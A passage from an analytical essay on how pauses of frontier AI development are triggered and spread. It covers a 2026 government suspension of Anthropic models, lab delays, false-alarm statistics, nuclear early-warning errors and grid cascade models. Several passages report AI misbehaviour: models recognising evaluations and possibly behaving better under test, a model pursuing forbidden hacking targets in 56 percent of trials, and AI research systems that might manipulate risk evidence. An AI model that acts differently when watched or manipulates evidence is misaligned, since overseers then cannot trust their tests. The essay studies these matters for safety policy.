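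Access came back in stages. Anthropic's staff met officials in Washington on June 15. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Restoring the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services took separate work. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

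The directive was not strictly a tripwire, because the government had announced no threshold in advance. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Perez, an executive order signed ten days earlier had expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. The case is therefore poor evidence about how a well-specified government trigger would work, but much better evidence about what happens when one party decides what to stop and another controls the means of stopping it.

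Anthropic also argued that the stop was unjustified. It found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the stop cut off Americans, whom the order had allowed to use the model, while anyone could still get the same capability from other models.

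### What the withdrawal changed elsewhere

The closest case to a stop spreading from one lab to another came later in June, when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, Perez reports, and the government relied on voluntary agreements rather than an export order. The same government was behind both Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's delay, and there is no sign that the withdrawal triggered anything in OpenAI's own rules.

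Other developers had a reason to change their switches. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A lab with such controls could obey a similar order without shutting out users the order didn't cover. Governments might then be more willing to issue such orders, because they would cause less disruption. It is not publicly known whether any lab has followed the advice.

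The clearest effect was on how companies plan to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If weaker models can do what the jailbroken model does, as Anthropic says they could in June, the first score would be low. A government could still disagree about the other three scores, but it would be using the same scale as the companies. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

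No public evidence shows that a rival sped up to exploit Anthropic's absence, or that another state tightened or loosened its rules in response. As with Astra, either could have happened quietly.

### Anthropic's November delays

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out several voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Press reports tended to merge them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attached the six weeks to a model's public release, for example, when they applied to the training of the next model. The steps differ in what they hold back and how they end:

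| What Anthropic held back | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were below the standard needed | When the filters improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening controls | No date announced |
| Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for the next model | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | January at the earliest |
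| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | To slow the process of AI building better AI | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The pause on general releases looks most like a tripwire, because Anthropic measured something, found it below a standard and stopped. But outsiders do not know the standard, so they cannot tell when Anthropic will meet it. The training delay was a precaution. Amodei said it was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

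Amodei hopes these steps will influence other labs through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, so competitors copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, one lab stopping can make another more likely to stop. Anthropic feared the opposite when it dropped its apparent promise to pause alone.

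The first reactions are inconclusive. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not announce a matching pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay. But the rise is hard to interpret, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. In the five days to December 5, no other lab or government is known to have paused, accelerated or changed a rule in response.

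People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

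The two figures measure different things. A lab can lose weeks in the race for the next product while its researchers keep finding better methods, and Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research. Amodei expects that work to recover some, "but far from all", of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model. If Anthropic applied the wait throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, the model's median delay to full automation of that research would be about two weeks. A rival deciding whether to follow Anthropic or overtake it would need to know which of these delays mattered.

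### When nobody stops anything

All of these cases involve stops that did happen, but some people would say that the more common failure is not stopping at all. Perez's incident data support them. Perez started with some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the cases, or about 970 incidents, leaving about 240 in which anyone or anything stopped the system.

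Cases where a stop was possible but did not happen were also coded for what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, this was mostly the legal or institutional power to intervene, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical means. A lab with a clear rule and a person in charge can therefore still fail to stop its agents. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, because the victim had to stop an attack that OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible for.

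The 80 percent figure comes from incidents of harm, though, so it leaves out any stop that came early enough to prevent harm. The Astra pause would be missing from the data whether it prevented an attack or was completely unnecessary. The figure therefore can't show what share of dangers go unstopped, or how missed alarms compare with false ones. It also covers many kinds of AI harm, whereas the labs' tripwires apply to a handful of the most capable models.

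Coding the reports with models from two laboratories guards against the quirks of any one model, but models trained on much the same text may misread a report in the same way. Such errors would reverse the finding that non-stops outnumbered stops only if the models had missed a stop in more than a third of the incidents where they found none.

The objection is probably right about AI harms in general, and it gives good reason not to treat every extra stop as a malfunction. But the links between parties still matter. Perez argues that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. A developer, a cloud provider and a customer might each be able to halt only part of what an agent is doing, in which case failing to coordinate their stops would mean stopping too little.

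## False alarms and missed alarms

Each extra trigger is another chance to catch a dangerous model, but also another chance to stop work unnecessarily. The balance depends on how accurate the triggers are and whether their errors are independent or occur together.

### Ten triggers and a quorum

Suppose ten labs and governments each have a trigger with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, and the triggers err independently. The chance that all ten get through a year without a false alarm is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore 18.3 percent, which is about one year in every five and a half. Each party can call its own trigger reliable, but if a stop in one place tends to spread, each faces a yearly risk of a mistaken stop closer to 18.3 percent than to 2 percent.

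A quorum rule, which acts only when at least k of n separate signals agree, can lower the chance of acting on a false alarm. The chance that exactly one of the ten signals gives a false alarm in a given year is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7 percent. Requiring two signals to agree rules out those cases and leaves a 1.6 percent chance that at least two give false alarms in the same year. If the two must fall in the same month, the chance is about 0.15 percent.

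Now suppose all ten triggers depend on one source, which exposes them to a common-cause error. When the source fails, all ten fire, and otherwise none does. The chance of at least one false alarm is 2 percent, and so is the chance that at least two triggers agree. The group has fewer false alarms than before, but the quorum filters out none of them, and all ten parties raise each one at the same moment.

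Real triggers probably fall in between. If a tenth of each trigger's false alarms come from a shared fault and the rest are independent, requiring three triggers to agree leaves a 0.26 percent yearly chance of a false stop. If all the false alarms were independent, the chance would be 0.09 percent. A stricter quorum can't lower the chance below 0.2 percent, because the shared fault has a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each year and sets off every trigger at once.

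Shared sources also make a second alarm weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a real danger arises in 1 percent of years, and a trigger catches it 80 percent of the time but also fires in 2 percent of years without it. When one such trigger fires, the danger is real about 29 percent of the time. That rises to 94 percent when two independent triggers fire, but stays at 29 percent if both rely on the same source. A government that sees two labs stop therefore learns fairly little from the second stop until it knows where each lab got its evidence.

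### What a quorum misses

A quorum also makes a real danger easier to miss. The table keeps the 80 percent detection rate and assumes that the triggers miss dangers independently.

| Triggers able to see the danger | Missed if one alarm is enough | Missed if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

When ten parties are watching, requiring a second alarm before acting causes almost no additional missed dangers. But a danger in an unreleased model may be visible only to the lab that built it and perhaps one outside tester. A rule that requires both to agree will miss more than a third of real dangers, which is worse than relying on either alone. If only the lab can see the danger, the two-alarm requirement is never met. And if all the triggers rely on one test that misses the danger 20 percent of the time,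 adding more triggers doesn't lower that rate.

Quorums therefore suit evidence that many parties can examine, such as a released model or a public incident. They work poorly while a lab is training a model in private, when several of the labs' own tripwires are supposed to operate.

### How good AI capability signals are

The 2 percent and 80 percent figures are invented, and AI triggers have fired too rarely to provide real ones. But there is recent evidence about how the signals go wrong.

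Leaked test answers, or contamination, produce false alarms. OpenAI had to consider this when Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Contamination therefore doesn't explain away Astra's ability.

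Fresh tests tend to be small, though. On 20 tasks with one attempt at each, a model that succeeds half the time on average would usually score between 30 and 70 percent. If the threshold were 60 percent, that model would reach it by chance about one time in four.

Results also change with the effort that testers put in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for models limited to 2.5 million tokens, and newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A government threshold set at eight times the current length would have been 24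 months away by the older estimate and about 14 by the newer one. The token limit also matters, because an attacker can let a model work for longer than the testers did.

The number of attempts can matter as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security assessment, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Whether that model counts as able to do the task therefore depends on the scoring rule.

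Evaluators don't always reach the same verdict, partly because they test for different things. On Irregular's test against real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" tier. OpenAI nonetheless rated Astra Critical. Both findings can be right, but a lab whose threshold was one solved Elite challenge would not have stopped. The difficulty labels also may not reflect what is difficult for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges (17 percent) than on the easy ones (14 percent), although chance could explain so small a gap.

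Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In June, Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak.

Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with, because they can produce missed alarms that look like good test results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Their benchmark measures how reliably each model recognises evaluations and how easily models can recognise each evaluation. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

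However, recognising a test is different from changing behaviour because of it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats the two as separate questions in its study of 37 openly available models. It concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmark measured. A lab that checks for one kind and finds none can't assume that its model lacks the others.

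OpenAI tested Astra's conduct by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring if it believed the situation was real, but much less so if it recognised a trap.

### One tester for many triggers

Few organisations can test models at this level, so triggers set by different parties often depend on the same testers. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Earlier in 2026, it tested both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found them about equally good at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both could complete a simulated attack on a company network, but the network had no active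 defences.

The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its simulated networks have had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. If this makes attacks look easier than they are, it does so for every lab's model. The institute could be right that two models are equally capable and still overstate what both could do against a real company. Using the same test for every lab makes comparisons fairer, but one lab's results can't be used to confirm another's.

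This would be a problem for any quorum. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each raised an alarm based on the institute's results, a rule that counted organisations would produce three votes from one measurement. To count properly, whoever applied the rule would have to trace each alarm back to its test.

Separate reviewers would help, but few are available. Anthropic wants outside reviewers who have long experience of dangerous-capability tests and no financial interest in the company. It notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that these systems might manipulate the evidence. If several labs used the same model for that research, their assessments could share its errors.

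### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

When the evidence is weak, a lab can choose whether to risk a false alarm or a missed one. OpenAI (with Astra) and Anthropic (in May 2025) both acted because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic has since written this caution into its sabotage threshold, which applies once a model could plausibly do the damage.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true ability is above 50 on some scale, and test scores have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. A lab that waits until it is 95 percent confident of danger acts on scores above about 66, while a lab that acts unless it is 95 percent confident of safety acts on scores above about 34. The table shows how often each policy is wrong.

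| True ability | Lab waits for proof of danger | Lab acts unless it can rule danger out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (safe) | False alarm 0.4% of the time | False alarm 74% of the time |
| 60 (dangerous) | Missed alarm 74% of the time | Missed alarm 0.4% of the time |

The cautious policy nearly eliminates missed alarms in this example, but most tests of the safe model end in a stop. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile if a stop causes a delay of a few weeks and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. If a better test reduced the typical error to 5 points, the cautious lab's false alarms for the safe model would fall from 74 to 36 percent, and the lab would still almost never miss the dangerous one.

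A lab that stops because it could not rule out a danger has weaker evidence than one that stops because it found the danger, but a rival or a foreign government may see only that the lab stopped, and can easily misread why. If several cautious labs use the same imprecise test, their false alarms will tend to occur at the same time.

### Four false alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear early-warning systems have long produced alarms that people had to judge quickly. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the American system as a cross-check between two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, analyses the data and confers with the other command posts about anything ambiguous.

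The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also picked up many other things. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 of the second kind. Over those 18 months, they held only four "threat assessment conferences", the next level up, which bring in more senior people. They had never held the final kind, which includes the president. In effect, the system used a cannot-rule-out standard for minor steps such as a conference and required more evidence before each more serious step.

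*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, counts five threat assessment conferences because it includes one on June 6, 1980. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, mentions only a lower-level conference that day, which supports the senators' count.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post all showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane left without him. A president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to former CIA director Robert Gates's account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Within minutes, officers checked the satellite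 and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack.

Software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive calls the popular explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility.

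The three command posts showed the same attack only because they were all displaying the same false data, so a rule that required several screens to match would have confirmed the false alarm.

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. Within two minutes, the command was ordering bomber crews to start their engines. About ten minutes later, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed. The sensors showed no missiles, and neither did NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route. Officers suspected an error almost at once, but their conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

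The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. As a result, the command posts' displays did not match, which helped officers recognise the error. A more consistent fault might have been more convincing.

The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

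The same chip had caused a six-second alarm on May 28. It failed again on June 6, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. A program installed after June 3 to catch the error missed it. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have recognised a genuine attack if it had arrived among stray data.

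Strategic Air Command then changed its rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD before alerting the crews. This was a quorum of two, with the signals reaching the officer by different routes. Some of the underlying equipment took longer to fix, and GAO (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers.

Independent sensors can still agree by coincidence. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alert. At the rate of early 1980, there was about a 0.8 percent chance that a possible threat would come up for evaluation in any given half hour, assuming such events were spread evenly.

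Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one missile launch from the United States, and then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that sunlight had reflected off high clouds above a Montana missile base at just the angle to look like rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to give its leaders about 30 minutes' warning, up from the roughly 15 minutes its ground radars could provide.

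Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note accompanying Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the report was false. The website Russia Matters reports that he also considered the ground radars, which showed no attack.

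The radar check was weaker than it sounds, because radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. If the radars gave 15 minutes' warning and the satellites gave 30, they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov decided about ten minutes too early for the radars to help much, so he relied mainly on the oddly small number of missiles reported and his knowledge that the new system had flaws. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the satellite had reported hundreds. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the American missile fields from a different angle.

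On January 25, 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a large rocket rising near Norway, but their operators didn't know what it was. It was a Norwegian–American research rocket built to study the northern lights. Norway had sent notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket was bigger than any of the 607 Norway had launched before, and it resembled an American submarine missile. Such a missile could have hit Russia's northern submarine bases in five or six minutes, and a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before impact would have had about eight minutes to decide. *NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998), a US senator's speech, includes David Hoffman's *Washington Post* reporting on the incident.

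The crews kept tracking it. According to Blair (1997), senior officers saw after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, that it was heading far out to sea. Forden also credits Russia's satellites, which watched the American missile fields and would have shown that no mass attack was under way. But Hoffman notes that those satellites could not see missiles launched from the ocean, so they couldn't have identified this one. The error came to light mostly because the same radars tracked the object for longer.

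Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger 3 out of 10 and doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day. He says Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. If so, the main protection against a false alarm was a rule that did not rely on radar warnings.

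### How far the comparison with AI goes

In all four cases, people settled the matter within about half an hour, and they would soon have known anyway from whether missiles landed. Capability ratings take much longer. OpenAI's rating of Astra took more than three weeks. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and it is required to hold a full outside review on its own initiative only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

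Even then, it may never become clear whether an alarm was false or missed. If a lab stops and improves its safeguards, and nothing bad happens, either the alarm was false or the safeguards worked. If an attack does happen, investigators may still disagree about whether the attackers needed the model.

NORAD's officers had thousands of detections to learn from, but it is very hard to learn how often AI triggers are wrong. To show with 95 percent confidence that a trigger's false-alarm rate is no more than 2 percent a year, someone would have to run it for about 150 years without a false alarm. Three labs with four thresholds each could accumulate that much operation in 12 or 13 years by pooling their records, but they would have replaced their models and tests many times by then. They would also need to agree on which alarms had been false.

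A lab has more time than Petrov did. It can pause, ask another team to write a different test, and resume if the first result doesn't hold up. The nuclear cases suggest that the second test should measure something else in a different way. In 1979, the satellites and radars helped because they did this, while more screens showing NORAD's data did not help. It isn't clear that AI testers have anything as independent, because two tests written by separate teams could both fail if the model recognises that it is being tested.

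The comparison with NORAD fits alarms about what an AI agent is doing better than alarms about what a model could do. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff can look at the agent's actions and the systems it touched, much as NORAD's officers looked at the raw sensor data. The staff may be able to tell within minutes whether the agent really broke into something, if it couldn't tamper with the records.

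## How one stop can set off others

A lab that has a false alarm loses some working time. The stop affects other labs only if they react to it, and a small difference between their rules can determine whether none or all of them react.

### The threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how to calculate such reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each actor in the model has two options, such as stopping or carrying on, and the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one. An actor's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks and it acts too.

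Suppose each of five labs has a threshold, which is the number of other labs that must stop before it does. Lab A's own test has raised an alarm, so its threshold is 0 and it stops first. Labs B, C, D and E have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lab A's stop is enough to stop Lab B, those two stops are enough to stop Lab C, and so on until one alarm has stopped all five labs.

If Lab B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, Lab A still stops, but Labs B and C both wait for a second lab to stop, and none does. The cascade ends after one lab, although the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average threshold to the distribution of thresholds for this kind of reason.

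Counting the labs whose threshold is no higher than the number of labs already stopped shows whether a cascade will go further. If that count is larger than the number already stopped, the cascade continues; otherwise it ends.

| Labs already stopped | Labs due to stop, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Labs due to stop, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (cascade ends) |
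| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, all five labs stop if any second lab has an alarm of its own. A group that is safe against single alarms can therefore still be badly exposed to a common-cause error, such as leaked test answers, that sets off two alarms at once.

A lab can't tell from its own rule which kind of group it belongs to. Suppose Labs B to E each pick a threshold from 1 to 4 at random, without telling one another. Lab A's alarm then stops all five labs in 125 of the 256 possible combinations, or 49 percent. A lab that picked 4, the highest threshold, would still stop 25 percent of the time. It would need to know the other labs' thresholds to do better than guess. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that labs and governments file their planned responses in a common registry, partly so that someone can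 model cascades in advance.

None of the three leading labs' published rules treats a rival's pause as a reason to stop. But in Granovetter's model, a lab's threshold is the number of others that must stop before it would gain more than it loses by stopping too. A lab can therefore have a threshold without writing it down, and its executives may not know the number until a rival stops. Some labs may have no threshold, if Karnofsky is right that they would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the original group of five, if Lab B sped up instead of stopping, the stops would not spread to the labs after it.

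The one recent test was OpenAI's pause of Astra in August 2026, which no other lab is known to have followed. This is equally consistent with the next lab waiting for a second stop and with the labs ignoring one another. Anthropic had also paused some training that summer but disclosed it only in September, so in August other labs knew of only one stop. The August pause is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if two leading labs publicly stopped in the same week.

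In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see everyone else. In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts adapted it to a network, where each actor sees only its neighbours and acts once a certain share of them have acted. *Social Contagion* (2013), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which that share is one third and action spreads over four steps.

Who watches whom can matter as much as the thresholds. Suppose five labs each stop once half of the labs they watch have stopped. If they form a ring and each watches only its two neighbours, one lab's stop is enough to make both its neighbours stop, and the remaining two labs follow. If each lab instead watches all four others, only a quarter of the labs it watches have stopped, so no other lab follows. A lab or government that watches one close rival is therefore easier to set off than one that watches the whole industry.

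### Cascades of loosening

The same arithmetic applies to relaxing safeguards. If the five labs have the same thresholds of 0 to 4 for relaxing their safeguards, one careless lab leads the other four to relax theirs too.

The published rules do refer to rivals when it comes to loosening safeguards. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause can let the company adjust its safeguards if one rival's are weaker, which amounts to a threshold of 1. Mengesha objects that such provisions relax a commitment without making anyone better at handling the danger. If four labs had such a clause and a fifth was careless, the careless lab's threshold would be 0 and the others' would be 1, so all four could loosen in a single round. Raising one lab's threshold to 2 would only delay that lab by a round. This cascade is much harder to break than the one in which each lab waited for one more stop than the last.

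Under OpenAI's clause, a change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but this limit could weaken as more labs loosen their safeguards. Suppose each poorly protected model gives attackers an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The first such model adds 10 percentage points to the total risk, the second adds 9, and the fifth adds only 6.6. Each later lab could truthfully say that it had added less risk than the one before, even as the total rose to 41 percent.

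A fixed baseline, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use for weapons risk, would avoid this problem. Having to announce any change could also deter OpenAI from using its clause. Still, the rules as written let loosening spread between labs more easily than caution, because a rival's carelessness can change what a lab has to do and a rival's caution mostly can't.

### Solar panels that all switched off at 50.2 hertz

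Outside stock exchanges, where one trading halt can affect the next, power grids offer some of the best-documented cases of protective triggers that combine badly. These cases show how settings that make sense for each device can endanger the whole system. They can't be used to estimate how likely an AI cascade is, because a power line that switches off shifts its load to other lines within a second, while a lab that pauses doesn't shift its training run to a rival's computers.

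The European grid runs at 50 hertz from Portugal to Turkey, and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use. According to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, says in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) that one purpose of such limits is to stop small generators from keeping a disconnected part of the network live, which could endanger people.

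The rule was harmless when Germany had few solar panels. By mid-2012, the country had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that around 9 gigawatts could switch off together on a sunny day. Döring's worst case was 14 gigawatts, but the European grid held enough reserve to replace 3 gigawatts.

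A modest surplus of power could therefore have turned into a huge shortage. The frequency would then have dropped, and at 49.5 hertz another set of German plants, totaling 27 gigawatts of capacity, would have switched off. This never happened, but the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during disturbances in 2003 and 2006, before there were enough solar panels for their shutdown to cause such a shortage.

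Changing the settings was slow. A 2012 ordinance required new settings on about 400,000 existing systems, and most needed a visit from an installer. Döring expected installers to manage 11,000 a month at best. At that rate the work would take 36 months, but the ordinance allowed only 29. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was behind schedule by August 2014 because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. The estimated cost was up to €175 million, plus administration.

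The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German grid technology forum FNN, recommended two kinds of fix. Some inverters (the devices that connect solar panels to the grid) would lower their output gradually as the frequency rose. Others would still switch off, but at frequencies that varied by inverter type. German inverters now reduce their output continuously, according to Clean Energy Wire.

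Spreading out the thresholds made the grid safer, but in the five-lab example, evenly spread thresholds let one alarm stop all five labs. The results differ because the actions have opposite effects on the signal. When a few panels reduce their output, the surplus shrinks, so the other panels are less likely to reduce theirs. Each lab that stops adds to the number of stopped labs, which brings the next lab closer to its threshold.

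If an AI industry standard gave every lab the same threshold on the same test, labs with similar models would tend to stop together, much like the German solar panels. Staggering the thresholds, as Germany did, would prevent that, but it would also let some labs continue with models that others considered too dangerous.

ENTSO-E also calculated that no more than 4,500 megawatts of output across the whole interconnected grid should be set to switch off at 50.2 hertz, which corresponds to about 6,000 megawatts of installed capacity. Even after the planned German and Italian retrofits, more than 8,000 megawatts of capacity would still have had that setting. No household or country acting alone could have worked out the limit from its own equipment, so ENTSO-E had to add up the settings in 17 countries and propose how to share out the allowance.

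### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, where several power lines touched trees that the utility had failed to trim. Their load shifted to other lines. At 4:05 p.m., the important Sammis–Star line switched off although nothing was wrong with it.

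The relay that switched it off was watching for short circuits. It did so by dividing the voltage on the line by the current:

Z = V ÷ I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z drops. An overload on a weakened grid can have the same effect. With the voltage at about 91 percent of normal and the current at 120 percent of the line's rating, Z was about three quarters of its value at full load (0.91 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.76). The relay could not distinguish this from a short circuit far down the line, so it switched the line off, as it was designed to do.

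Thirteen more major lines switched off in the same way over the next five minutes. Without those relays, each line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into an object below, and operators might have had time to act. Instead, the final collapse took about three minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units, most of which were working properly and reacting to conditions on the grid.

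An earlier, smaller stop could have prevented the larger one. Investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The local utility had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

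Automatic switches also stopped the blackout from spreading further. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York switched off early and separated the failing region from its neighbours. Most of New England was cut off too, but it had roughly as much power as it needed and stayed lit. Investigators considered whether a region could have protected itself by disconnecting sooner, but advised against it because the separation might have caused its own instability and nothing that day would have given a clear enough signal in time.

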